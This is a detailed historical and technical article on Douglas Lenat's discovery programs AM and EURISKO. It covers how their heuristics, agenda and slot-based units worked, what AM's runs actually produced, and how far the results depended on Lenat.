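# Machine discovery by explicit heuristics and self-improvement in early AI systems

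## Heuristics, search and the idea of a discovery program

A discovery program looks for new concepts, laws or designs, whereas most programs answer a question someone has already posed. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) built discovery programs in the 1970s and early 1980s. Two of the best known are by Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University: AM, which explored elementary mathematics, and its successor EURISKO, which Lenat also applied to a war game and to computer chips. Both programs started from rules of thumb that people had written by hand, rather than learning from large collections of examples as present-day AI systems do. EURISKO could also change its own rules, which makes it an early working attempt at a program that improves itself.

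The ideas behind these programs are older. In 1945 the mathematician George Polya published *How to Solve It*, a book of advice on mathematical reasoning. In the following decade Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working mainly at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, began to write programs that reason by selective trial and error. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon date the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, to 1955 and the General Problem Solver to about 1957. John McCarthy created the Lisp programming language in 1959–60. From the mid-1960s a group at Stanford built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Lenat began his work in that setting. In a talk in February 1976, Lenat (1976) presented a model of how new ideas form and said that it was only the standard paradigm of heuristic search. His thesis on AM followed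 in July. He conceived EURISKO the same year, entered its designs in game tournaments in 1981 and 1982, and published the main papers on it in 1983.

### Search, and how a rule shortens it

Newell and Simon reduce a problem to a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which picks out a good one. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test, a procedure called generate-and-test. The search space is the set of all candidates that a program could build with its operations, and it is usually enormous. If each step offers B choices, a search D steps deep has B^D paths, so ten choices per step produce a million paths after six steps.

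Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries the 100^10 combinations blindly will need, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can adopt the rule of leaving a dial alone once it clicks and going on to the next. Each dial then takes about fifty tries on average, and the whole safe about five hundred.

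The rule works because the clicks carry information about where the solution lies. Newell and Simon generalize this point. If solutions are scattered at random through the space, no search method can beat another except by luck. For one method to do better, the space must contain some pattern, the program must be able to detect it, and the generator must behave differently as a result.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, prunes or judges steps in a search without guaranteeing success. In AM and EURISKO it takes the form of an explicit if-then rule. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) contrasts a heuristic proper with a maxim in Polya's style, such as the advice to compose two operations (apply one to the result of the other) and study the result. With a hundred operations, that advice yields ten thousand ordered pairs, and every composition adds one more operation to the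 stock. Lenat called this kind of rule "an explosive". His version composes two operations only if the outputs of one overlap heavily with the inputs of the other, both already rate highly, and either a conjecture connects them or the overlap also holds in the opposite direction.

Lenat explained why heuristics work by assuming continuity, meaning that an action that suited one situation will probably suit a similar one, and so will similar actions. The assumption fails often enough to be dangerous. For example, drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it misleads in real analysis, because the drawn curve will almost certainly be smooth and the conjecture may concern functions that are not. Lenat therefore treated continuity as a useful fiction, good for fields where people know a lot but not enough to replace judgment with a fixed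 procedure. This means that a program moving into a new field may need new heuristics.

### Choosing what to study

Lenat's thesis *AM* (1976) dealt with how to propose questions that are both interesting and manageable, which is usually harder than answering a question already posed. Lenat illustrated the difference with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which a party has to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A program that solves the puzzle has a starting position, a goal and a list of legal moves, but the person who invented it had none of these. Lenat later applied the same standard to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the possible structures of molecules, and classed it as a problem solver even though it found structures that chemists had missed.

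A discovery program therefore lacks the ready-made test on which generate-and-test depends. AM instead used some heuristics to generate candidates and others to estimate interestingness, meaning whether a concept deserved more work. In most search programs of the period, heuristics only pruned a space that the legal moves had already defined, so removing a heuristic left the program with more to examine. Lenat observes that AM had less to do when a heuristic was removed, because its search space was defined only by the rules that generated it.

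One short generating rule in AM can yield several new operations and conjectures. Given an operation f that takes two inputs of the same kind, the rule defines a new operation g(x) = f(x, x) for AM to examine. It produces squaring from multiplication and doubling from addition. Subtraction gives an operation whose result is always zero, which is a simple conjecture to check. Set union gives a similar conjecture, that the union of a set with itself is the same set.

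Each of these steps looks obvious in hindsight, and Lenat offered an explanation. Squaring is easy to trace back to multiplication because only a few paths lead from a finished idea to simpler ones. A researcher starting from multiplication faces a great many possible next steps, nearly all of them dull. Polya's advice can therefore help a person understand an existing proof but give little help in finding a new one. Similarly, a neat chain of rules leading to a famous concept is easy to construct afterwards, but this does not show that a discovery program would have followed that chain unaided.

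Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes theory formation as a cycle. The program gathers examples of its newest concepts, looks for regularities in them, turns the regularities into conjectures, and defines new terms that make the useful conjectures shorter to state. It then repeats the cycle with the new terms. Occasionally the program should also add heuristics that summarize its experience and, more rarely, change how it represents knowledge.

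Few fields allow a machine to do all this alone. A program could propose experiments in molecular biology, but it would have to wait for a person to carry them out. Mathematics, games and programming were the main exceptions in Lenat's day, because the computer could run the experiments itself. In other fields a simulation may serve instead, but it limits what the program can discover. A program that experiments inside a simulator of Newton's physics may rediscover or restate Newton's laws, but it will never arrive at Einstein's. The proportion of useful candidates also matters. Lenat remarks in *EURISKO* (1983) that if one candidate in five were useful, nobody would need a program to find them, and that if one in a billion were, the search would be beyond the machines of the 1980s.

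### Units, slots and programs that other programs can edit

AM and EURISKO stored each concept in a record called a unit, or frame. A unit has named fields called slots (Lenat's AM thesis called them facets), which hold information such as a definition, examples, generalizations and conjectures. EURISKO's unit for set union, for example, had one slot listing the classes the operation belongs to and another holding its worth, which is the program's rating of its value from 0 to 1000. Set union had a worth of 650. AM began with 115 concepts and most of their slots blank, and it worked entirely by choosing a slot and trying to fill it.

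Units also contain links from specific concepts to more general ones, which reduce the number of rules a program has to consider. AM's heuristics about operations were stored in the unit for operations. To work on a particular kind of operation, the program followed the links upward and collected the rules along the way. Lenat estimated that it had to consider only about the logarithm of the total number of rules at any moment, but the saving was smaller in practice because too many rules were attached to general concepts.

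The contents of some slots were themselves small programs, in Lisp. Any modern computer holds its programs in the same memory as its data, so that in principle one program can alter another. Lisp makes this convenient, because a Lisp program is a nested list and lists are what the language is designed to manipulate. A few instructions suffice to take a program apart, replace a word and run what results. Lenat gives this definition of a set of sets:

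```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The code takes any object s and returns "true" or "false". The first line checks that s meets the definition of a set, and the second checks that every element of s does too. To generalize the concept, AM could replace the word Set with List in both places, and the code would then test for lists of lists. AM would treat the edited code as the definition of a worthwhile concept, create a unit for it, and perhaps look for examples later.

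A variation operator makes a new candidate by changing or combining old ones. The one used here swaps one symbol for another, without any understanding of sets or lists. The result is meaningful because the definition is so short and so close to the mathematics that nearly every word in it expresses an idea. In a page of intricate code, most swaps would break something. The hit rate, which is how often variation yields a meaningful and useful candidate, therefore depends heavily on how the program's author writes the concepts down.

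A unit can hold a heuristic as easily as a mathematical concept. Once heuristics are stored as data, a program can apply its variation operators to them, as EURISKO did.

### The slow work of gathering rules

Lenat had a practical reason for wanting programs to find their own rules. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a physician for the diagnostic program MYCIN, and translated the answers into rules. Lenat called this transfer the central problem of building expert systems. Specialists could readily state the facts of their field, but they had trouble stating the judgmental rules by which they used those facts, since they seldom thought about them explicitly and textbooks hardly ever printed them. Interviewers sometimes had to confront an expert with a case in which the expert's own decision contradicted the rules the expert had just given.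 A better interface between expert and machine would speed up the typing but do little to help someone who could not put a rule into words. Lenat proposed instead to remove both the expert and the interviewer and let the program learn from its own experiments.

Some fields had no experts to interview. Lenat argued that in young and fast-growing subjects, a discovery program might be the quickest way to get a first set of useful concepts and rules. In the *Computers and Thought Lecture*, Lenat (1977) also hoped to take the mystery out of how people create new science and art, and to build tools that would extend human abilities.

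The argument for automating the discovery of heuristics was roughly as follows. Heuristics can guide a program to new concepts, but as it moves into new areas, the old heuristics become less useful and it needs others. The study of heuristics is itself a field with its own objects and regularities, so a program should be able to discover heuristics in the same way that it discovers mathematics. The argument depends on this last step, which assumes that a rule tolerates small changes as well as a definition like the one for sets of sets.

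An example that Lenat used for a different purpose gives reason to doubt that a program can reliably revise rules by editing their text alone. An expert system for chemical spills has three rules, which prescribe lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. When the lime runs out, an obvious repair is to replace "lime" with "lye" in all three, since lye also neutralizes acid. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid but fail for sulphuric acid, because lime forms an insoluble compound with it that settles out of the liquid, while the compound formed with lye dissolves. The text of the rules doesn't show which substitutions will work. A program would need to store the reason for each rule, and reasons are even harder to extract from experts than rules are. By 1983 Lenat conceded that discovering heuristics had proved much more difficult than it looked in 1976, though he reported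 that EURISKO had begun to discover them.

### What the evidence can establish

Most of what we know about AM and EURISKO comes from Lenat's own detailed accounts of their runs. The AM thesis prints traces of the program, including a task-by-task summary of "a good run", and describes experiments in which Lenat altered the starting concepts and the heuristics. Such records can establish that a program produced a certain concept, and by what steps. They are much weaker evidence of how often it produced worthless ones, or how far the results depended on the user, because Lenat wrote the rules, selected the run and judged the outcome. Both programs also tended to give their inventions clumsy names, which a human often replaced with better ones.

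The tournaments of 1981 and 1982 are a different sort of test, because Lenat controlled neither the rules nor the opponents. A win is good evidence that the winning design was strong, but it doesn't show how much of the design came from the program and how much from Lenat, or whether the method would succeed at anything else.

Programs such as BACON searched for laws in tables of scientific measurements. If the output matches a law that physicists already accept, readers do not have to rely on the author's judgment of its value. However, a person chose which quantities to put in the table, and historically that choice may have been a large part of the discovery.

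Critics and researchers can check whether the mechanism described for a discovery program is enough to produce the reported results by comparing the published description with the code or by rebuilding the program. A successful reconstruction is strong evidence that the mechanism is enough, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the original may have relied on something its author never wrote down or the second builder may have made a mistake.

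Recent experiments use a language model (a system trained on vast quantities of text) as the variation operator. The model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test determines which ones are kept. Researchers can repeat these runs, remove one component at a time and measure the difference, a degree of control that nobody had over AM. But a language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge, while swapping Set for List required none. Its successes are therefore poor evidence about what AM or EURISKO could do, but much better evidence about whether repeatedly proposing, testing and keeping changes can go on producing anything new.

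## AM: what its runs in mathematics produced

AM started with no concept of number and, in its better runs, arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and two well-known statements about primes. Lenat had the idea for it in autumn 1974 and wrote the code the following summer. A typical run went through about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time, or two hours of real time, while a person at the terminal watched the program print what it was doing.

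### What Lenat supplied

Lenat meant the 115 starting concepts to be roughly those of a four-year-old. He left out numbers, proof, infinity and abstract properties such as associativity. He included several kinds of collection, among them lists, which keep order and allow repeats, bags, which allow repeats but ignore order, and sets, which do neither. AM also had operations for inserting, deleting, joining and intersecting, and a test for equality.

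Other starting concepts were tools for making new operations from old ones. Compose combines two operations, and Coalesce can turn multiplication into squaring. Invert runs an operation backwards, and Restrict limits it to a narrower class of inputs or outputs. No four-year-old has such tools in explicit form, and Lenat acknowledged that AM combined a child's ignorance of most concepts with many adult heuristics.

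Each concept had room for about 25 kinds of facet, and Lenat had filled in about eight for each starting concept. AM could add more, and its record for prime numbers, in a late state, held three definitions, a list of examples, the borderline cases 2 and 3, the near misses 0 and 1, links to broader and narrower concepts, several conjectures, and a worth of 800.

The thesis prints 242 heuristics in an appendix and elsewhere gives the number as 250. They were spread unevenly across concepts, with 121 belonging to "any concept", seven to Coalesce, and none to set insertion.

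### How AM chose its next task

A task in AM was an action on one facet of one concept, such as "fill in examples of primes". A couple of hundred concepts with ten or twenty blank facets each allowed about 4,000 such tasks, but Lenat estimated that perhaps six were reasonable at a typical moment. AM therefore kept an agenda, a list of the tasks that some heuristic had proposed, in order of priority. The program's only control was a loop that took the top task, worked on it, and went back to the list.

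A heuristic that proposed a task had to supply a reason with a rating from 0 to 1000. AM combined the ratings R with fixed or current worths for the action, the facet and the concept:

```
priority = (√(sum of R²) / 1000) × (0.2 × action + 0.3 × facet + 0.5 × concept)
```

The first factor could not exceed 1. For example, the task of checking the examples of primes had four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100 for "check", 700 for "examples" and 800 for "primes", the second factor is 630, and the priority, the product of the two factors, is 408. The priority also set the task's budget, here about 41 seconds of processor time and 204 cells of memory.

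Lenat had no justification for this formula, a first guess that he never needed to change. His experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered. It mattered more that a new reason raised a task's priority and a repeated one did not. AM could not interpret the reasons, which were fixed English sentences. It could only check whether two sentences were identical, so the same consideration in different words counted twice. One extra reason, "focus of attention", favored tasks similar to the one AM had just finished.

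### What the rules did

Once it had a task, AM ran the relevant rules, starting with the most specific, until it had run them all or the budget ran out. Each action in the "then" part of a rule could add a task to the agenda, create a concept, or change an entry in a facet. Some of the rules, in paraphrase:

- If a yes-or-no test has had more than 100 possible inputs and at least ten seconds of trials, and it succeeds now and then but less than once for every twenty failures, propose the task of generalizing it, because a slightly looser test might be more interesting.
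- If an operation sends some of its inputs to an extreme kind of output, create a concept for the inputs that have that output.
- To fill in examples of an operation, run it on randomly chosen examples of its inputs.
- If every known output of an operation belongs to a narrower class than its record states, conjecture that this always holds, and narrow the record.

As the last of these rules shows, a conjecture in AM was always just a new entry in some facet. The program could state a famous theorem only if it already had a concept that made the statement short.

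Other rules judged interestingness. A structure counted as very interesting if all its elements were mildly interesting in the same way. A composition of two operations scored higher if the outputs of one were exactly the kind of thing the other accepted, and a concept scored higher if AM arrived at it again in a different way. Lenat also planned a facet for what made a concept dull, but dropped it because few features reliably marked a concept as boring, and a concept with several of them seemed unusual and therefore interesting.

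### From equality to numbers

Lenat printed a summary of 256 tasks from what he thought was perhaps AM's best run overall. The first forty mostly look for examples of sets, bags and lists and of simple operations on them. At task 41 AM looked for examples of equality and found hardly any, since two random structures are seldom equal. The rule about rarely satisfied tests then proposed generalizing equality, for a reason rated 363. In Lenat's illustration of the rule, AM tried 244 random pairs of lists and two of them matched.

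AM generalized a concept by weakening its definition. Two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. At task 42, AM dropped the first condition to produce a test that any two lists of the same length pass, and dropped the second to produce one that compares only the first elements. It also produced some versions that Lenat called losers.

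At task 44, AM applied Canonize to "same size" and "equal". Canonize takes a loose test and a strict one and looks for a function f such that x and y pass the loose test exactly when f(x) and f(y) pass the strict one. Here f had to turn structures of the same size into identical objects. AM built a function that replaced every element with the token T and put the results in a bag, so the lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T). AM then defined the class of all such bags.

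Lenat typed in the name "Numbers" for this class, which to AM was only a set of standard forms that it could treat like any other concept. He had also supplied Canonize, whose record already included suggestions to name the standard forms and restrict existing operations to them. Canonize is a general tool, but it is also almost exactly what a person would ask for to get from "same size" to "number", and the researcher Ken Haase later criticized AM on this point.

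AM followed the recommendation in tasks 45 to 52. The union of two bags of T's is a bag with as many T's as both together, so bag union restricted to numbers is addition. Bag difference became subtraction, and bag intersection gave the smaller of two numbers. Multiplication appeared at task 57, when AM tried out a starting concept that builds operations. One of the resulting operations replaced each element of a bag with a copy of a second bag and then removed the inner brackets, so a bag of two and a bag of three gave a bag of six. The task also produced several useless operations. AM later reached multiplication by other routes, including repeated addition, and multiplication's worth rose each time a new route led to it.

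Next AM compared (xy)z with x(yz), found that they were always equal, and merged them. Multiplication could now take a bag of numbers, which made its inverse useful. At task 90 AM defined an operation that returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is x. For 12 it gives (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3), which are the factorizations of 12.

### Primes, unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture

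AM obtained divisors at task 144 by pooling the numbers in all these bags. Taken literally, this method leaves out the divisor 1, so a prime would have only one divisor, itself. The later tasks do count 1, but they come after task 146, when the user gave AM a new algorithm for divisors because its own was slow. The primes in this run may therefore depend on code that a person typed in during the run, though the summary is too brief to tell.

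AM next applied its rule about extreme outputs. It treated sets with zero, one, two or three elements as extreme, and so created four classes of numbers, those with zero, one, two and three divisors. In a separate excerpt that Lenat printed from the program's output, AM found no numbers with zero divisors, one number with one, 24 with two and 11 with three. It then took 49 from the last group and found that it also belonged to two other concepts, odd numbers and perfect squares. The other numbers in that group were all perfect squares too, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the worth of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user renamed them "Primes".

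AM then searched the factorizations for patterns. Starting from those of 12, it proposed 13 conjectures, two of which held for all 26 numbers it had stored. One stated that every number has at least one factorization containing only primes. AM defined a new operation that returned only the prime factorizations, found that it always gave exactly one, and excluded 0 and 1 as exceptions. The resulting conjecture is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Lenat recognized it and named it "unique factorization".

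Because AM had recorded an analogy between multiplication and addition, it applied the same procedure to inverse addition, which returns every bag of numbers that add up to x. AM conjectured that one of the bags is always a pair of primes, found that 11 has no such pair, and changed "always" to "usually". Later it isolated the numbers that do have a pair. These seemed to include all the even numbers, and a check of the smallest cases found only two exceptions, 0 and 2. AM therefore conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It had 18 examples as evidence. Here too the user supplied the name.

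AM printed a warning that this conjecture would be "cute but useless". The warning came from one of its few meta-heuristics, which create, change or judge other heuristics. When a rule defined a concept from the extreme cases of an operation, this meta-heuristic added a note that conjectures linking the concept to that operation would probably be valuable. AM had defined primes from the extreme cases of divisors, which are related to multiplication but not to addition.

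The task summary of the good run describes a weaker result, that the sums for even numbers always include "a bag of primes", with no limit on the bag's size. It reports that the user named this Goldbach's conjecture. As worded, the claim is trivial, since any number above 1 is a sum of twos and threes. The wording may just be loose, but a reader could not tell from the summary alone whether AM had found the conjecture or Lenat had read it into the output. The excerpt settles this because it mentions pairs.

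In the last two tasks of the summary, AM restricted ordinary addition to primes. If p + q = r and all three are prime, then p or q must be 2, and the other two primes differ by 2, as 3 and 5 do. AM had found prime pairs, also called twin primes, by a route that Lenat considered bizarre.

### How much the user did

Lenat stated that AM made all these discoveries alone and had no help from the user in its best run. But his summary of that run lists three tasks in which the user supplied an algorithm, one each for square roots, factorizations and divisors. AM already had slower methods for all three, so the help may only have saved time, but the results about primes depend on these operations.

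The user could also interrupt, change the worth of a concept, or pick another task from the top of the agenda. Lenat estimated that good steering made AM two or three times faster, and said that the runs in the thesis had no such steering. Renaming a concept did not affect what AM did next, but it strongly affects how the reader sees the result. The name "Primes" makes "Numbers with 2 divisors" sound like a discovery, although it is one of four similar classes that AM created by the same rule.

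Lenat acknowledged that he had touched up the excerpt's wording and removed tasks he considered tangential or boring, as the gap between tasks 67 and 79 shows. Numbers with two divisors also appear at different points in the two records, at task 66 in the excerpt and task 149 in the summary.

Even so, the two records show that AM could get from equality to primes using rules that each have other uses. For example, the rule about extreme outputs also produced the concept of disjoint sets, and the same search for patterns led to both unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat chose a better-than-average run for the summary, but even that run missed some of the best discoveries AM made in others.

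### Counting the results

AM ended a run with about 300 concepts, of which it had created about 185. Lenat estimated that 25 of these new concepts were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. "Acceptable" meant only that a mathematician might have considered the idea. By this count, about one new concept in seven was clearly valuable and about two in three were at least defensible. The true hit rate was lower because AM discarded uninteresting ideas without making them into concepts.

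Later summaries credited AM with more than the thesis did. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, wrote that AM produced about three hundred new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics. The figure of three hundred matches the thesis's total only if the starting concepts are included, and half of three hundred is six times the number of winners in the thesis. The thesis's count is more detailed and safer to rely on.

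Some of the losers were very bad. One operation tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. AM also examined the set of even primes, which has one member, and composed Compose with itself until the result needed five operations as input. Lenat reckoned that AM had two moments of real insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection". However, AM spent only about half as many tasks on a loser as on a winner, so its ratings partly separated the two.

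One of the two insights concerned a class of numbers that AM defined, those with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. AM factored these numbers into primes and found a regularity, and Lenat then developed a small theory about them by hand. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity, although the rest of his results overlapped only partly with Lenat's. The episode is some of the best evidence in AM's favor. Lenat did not know about these numbers when he wrote the heuristics and was annoyed that the program spent time on them, so he can hardly have built in a path to them on purpose. However, most of the theory was Lenat's work.

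The other insight was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry: any whole-number angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles from a set that contains 0, 1 and the primes. It came after Lenat spent about two days adding some twenty geometric concepts, with no new heuristics. AM went on to define congruent and similar triangles. This is fair evidence that the heuristics were not specific to sets and numbers. However, Lenat noted that without anything equivalent to a diagram, AM was bound to propose many implausible conjectures in geometry.

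### What the experiments showed

Lenat also ran altered versions of AM, which showed that it needed some way to screen out weak tasks but did not need a precise ranking of the good ones. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Having it choose at random among the top twenty tasks slowed it by about the same factor. When he instead kept every proposed task, however weak, had AM choose at random from all of them, and gave the concepts equal worths, AM slowed by a factor of at least a hundred and its behavior became incoherent.

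Removing a starting concept could do more damage. Without equality, AM never found numbers and spent its time on dull facts about different kinds of collection. Looking back in 1983, Lenat called the heuristics AM's source of power, but this experiment shows that the starting concepts also mattered a great deal.

No one systematically ran the obvious companion experiment of removing heuristics one at a time. Each trial would have taken an hour or two of processor time. Lenat also could not easily trace the contribution of single rules, because he had often combined several of them into larger pieces of code. How well the rules as printed in English describe that code was later disputed.

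### No proof

AM had no concept of proof and could not prove anything. It tested a conjecture on the examples it had, looked at extreme cases and amended the statement if necessary. This method failed at task 220, when AM had found a few multiplications whose result was a perfect square, and in all of them the numbers multiplied were also perfect squares. It concluded that this was always so and merged two concepts, although 2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample. The error did no harm in that run. Lenat had sketched about 25 concepts and 100 heuristics for proof, and thought adding them would take a few hundred hours.

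### How the runs ended

AM had no goal and so no natural stopping point. A run ended when the computer's memory was full, but the quality of the work had usually begun to fall before then. In the good run, AM produced a batch of compositions of compositions at tasks 228 and 230, then spent tasks 232 to 252 on the useless ones among them. It never got far with remainders, greatest common divisors or exponents, and without them it could make little further progress in number theory. This is an early case of saturation, in which a discovery program keeps running but stops producing useful results.

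Lenat argued that AM's rules became less useful as it moved away from its starting concepts because it created new concepts but hardly any new heuristics. The rules for sets and operations were specific and effective because he had written them with those concepts in mind. Nobody had written rules for numbers or primes, so AM had to work on them with rules meant for objects of any kind. Lenat attributed part of the difficulty to heuristics being "compiled hindsight", since people usually see which rule would have helped only after they have explored the subject.

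A second obstacle was that the "if" part of a rule could contain almost any Lisp code, which made it hard for AM to inspect its own rules or build new ones. Lenat had not foreseen that it would need to. The closest AM came to building a rule was filling in a template, as when it attached the note about valuable conjectures to the concept of primes.

The explanation fits the record, but none of the experiments in the thesis tested it. Lenat could have written some heuristics about numbers by hand, added them to AM and seen whether it got further. Without such a trial, it is hard to tell whether AM was held back by the shortage of new rules, the shortage of memory or the missing concepts. Lenat nevertheless suspected that the right ten meta-heuristics would solve the problem. By 1979 he had proposed that AM's general rules about concepts would be enough once each heuristic was also stored as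 a concept, and he was building EURISKO on that assumption.

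## How EURISKO represented heuristics and chose what to do

Lenat wanted EURISKO to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered mathematical concepts. When he applied AM's methods to existing heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless and often harmful. Much of EURISKO's design came from his attempts to understand why.

### Why AM's method failed on rules

Lenat's first explanation for AM's limits was that the program could not inspect its own rules. Lenat and Harris (1977), in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, called this the main limitation of AM's design and proposed making each rule a concept with its own facets, such as its average cost, its origin and the reasons for following it. They were already rewriting AM in this way.

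Turning rules into concepts was not enough, because each heuristic's unit had only two working slots, one for the "if" part and one for the "then" part. Many of these slots held over a page of Lisp, and AM's variation operators usually broke code that long.

Lenat's definition of a set of sets, by contrast, takes two lines, and replacing Set with List in it gave a meaningful concept. Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs that return "true" or "false", rather than among mathematical concepts, and that a large share of those programs happen to define something a mathematician would recognize. He wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

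AM's hit rate, the share of its candidates that were useful, depended on what this reference calls representation match: small changes to the written form of a concept usually give another meaningful concept. Lisp matches elementary mathematics well because its designer, John McCarthy, drew on the logician Alonzo Church's notation for functions. Common mathematical functions are therefore short to write in Lisp, but the language was not designed to make heuristics short.

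Short definitions matter partly because there are fewer of them. With a vocabulary of 100 words, a program can write a million three-word expressions. Lenat estimated that a typical AM heuristic had about twenty blanks with 100 possible entries each, which makes 10^40 possible rules. A program that changes words without regard to their meaning has some chance of finding a useful idea that takes three words, but almost none if the idea takes twenty. Long passages also contain parts that depend on each other. In an example from Lenat and Harris, a program that replaces "prime" with "number" in one of several rules that work together probably has to do the same in the others.

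This suggests a second reason for AM's decline, besides the shortage of new heuristics. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and AM's operators became less effective.

Lenat also tried adding heuristics to AM by hand, an experiment missing from the thesis. He counted 125 of AM's first 200 new concepts as acceptable. That total matches the thesis's 25 winners and 100 acceptable concepts, though the thesis defined "acceptable" more loosely. Of the next 300, only 29 qualified. He then gave AM a rule that conjectures linking primes to addition are useless, and restarted it. AM found the same 29 concepts along with 260 poor ones, instead of 271. With a more general rule, which favored conjectures linking a concept to the operations used to define it, AM produced only 220 poor concepts but missed two of the 29 acceptable ones.

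The general rule therefore raised the hit rate from just under 10% to 11%. Lenat inferred that a few tens of new rules would be needed to keep AM at its early rate, but this is a long extrapolation from one small improvement. His experience with geometry was similar. In December 1980 he wrote that only specific geometry heuristics would prevent AM's collapse in that field, and by April 1981 he had reported that adding some had delayed the collapse.

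By 1983 Lenat considered a suitable representation even more necessary than new heuristics. He admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his conditions for success from the same runs they were meant to explain. Critics later proposed other explanations for AM's success.

### Dividing rules into small slots

From 1979 Lenat worked to remedy this by dividing the "if" and "then" parts among many small slots. He looked through the existing rules for recurring pieces of code. Many rules, for example, printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages into it, and deleted the printing commands from the rules. He did the same for other kinds of tests and actions until no general "if" or "then" slot remained. The average length of the code in a slot fell from about 60 lines to 3.

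Because a rule's contents were now spread over dozens of slots, a single edit affected only a few lines, even though the whole rule was not necessarily much shorter. The slot's name indicated what those lines should look like. For instance, an entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts was always a series of commands for creating units, and it took about ten seconds for each unit it created. A program with this information can make a sensible change much more often than one editing an unlabeled page of code.

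With enough kinds of slot, a single entry can replace a whole rule. EURISKO eventually recorded that any concept used to define another was also likely to appear in good conjectures about it. That link between two slots made the program look for such conjectures whenever it defined a new concept. By 1981 EURISKO had almost a thousand kinds of slot, and it added about one new kind for every seven heuristics it found.

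EURISKO could add slots while it ran because Lenat wrote it in RLL ("representation language language"), which he built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. RLL described its own structures in the same form as everything else, so a program could inspect and change them. It also moved units to disk when the computer's memory was full.

Lenat reported that as the slots became smaller, the old operators again produced a high percentage of "winners". This fits his explanation, but he gave no hit rates for the different slot sizes. He also changed EURISKO's rules and control structure over the same six years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the smaller slots.

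### One heuristic, slot by slot

Lenat printed the unit for Generalize-rare-predicate, the heuristic that led AM from equality to numbers. A predicate is a test that returns "true" or "false". The unit's main slots are as follows.

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| English statement | If a predicate is rarely true, create generalizations of it |
| If potentially relevant | The program has just finished a task on a predicate P, or is about to start one on an agenda |
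| If truly relevant | P returns "true" less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory |
| Then add task to agenda | Fill in the generalizations of P |
| Then conjecture | P is less interesting than expected; its generalizations may be better, and its specializations very bad |
| Then modify slots | Lower P's worth by 10% and that of its specializations by 50%; raise that of its generalizations by 20% |
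| Then print to user | The English statement, with P's name filled in |
| Then define new concepts | Empty |
| Generalizations | Modify-predicate, Generalize-concept |
| Specializations | Generalize-rare-set-predicate |
| Analogies | Weaken-overconstrained-problem |
| Examples | Good: from set equality to "same length". Bad: from set equality to "same first element" |
| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | Specialization of Modify-predicate, June 1978 |
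| History | One good example and one bad; two good tasks added; 9.4 seconds per use on average |

The conditions form a series of filters. The test for potential relevance is quick and rules out most situations, so the program rarely has to run the slower test that compares P with other predicates.

Suppose P is set equality, with a worth of 500. The rule lowers this to 450. If P has a specialization worth 400 and a generalization worth 500, the rule changes these to 200 and 600. It also adds a task to the agenda, and other heuristics do the generalizing if that task reaches the top. The rule's slot for defining new concepts is empty because the rule does not generalize anything itself.

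The slots from "generalizations" down have no direct effect when the rule runs. Other rules can read them to find how often this rule has succeeded or what it resembles. This rule's history is very short, and both examples concern the same predicate, so the history is little evidence of how well the rule worked.

To run the rule, EURISKO assembled a single piece of compiled code from the small slots on demand. Following the slots' definitions, it produced the compiled code from the uncompiled code of the whole rule. It built that from the code of the "if" and "then" parts, which it built from the individual conditions and actions. EURISKO stored the result and updated it if any of the pieces changed. Old rules that still had two large blocks of code could therefore run alongside new ones.

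### Slots and heuristics as units

Each kind of slot also had its own unit. The unit for IsA, the slot that listed the classes a unit belonged to, gave the slot a worth of 600 and recorded that any concept could have it. It also recorded Examples as the inverse of IsA, so if someone added "even numbers" to the IsA slot of 8, EURISKO would add 8 to the examples of even numbers.

Because slots were units, a heuristic could use a slot's value without specifying how EURISKO obtained it. For example, a rule could refer to all the classes that set union belongs to, including indirect ones, whether EURISKO had stored the list or had to compile it by following links. EURISKO could also start storing a frequently used value without changing the rules that used it. Lenat separated facts about a thing from facts about the unit that represented it. "The size of ships is large" might mean that ships are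 big, that there are many of them, or that their units take up a lot of memory. Slots that described the unit itself therefore had names beginning with "My", such as MyCreator and MySize.

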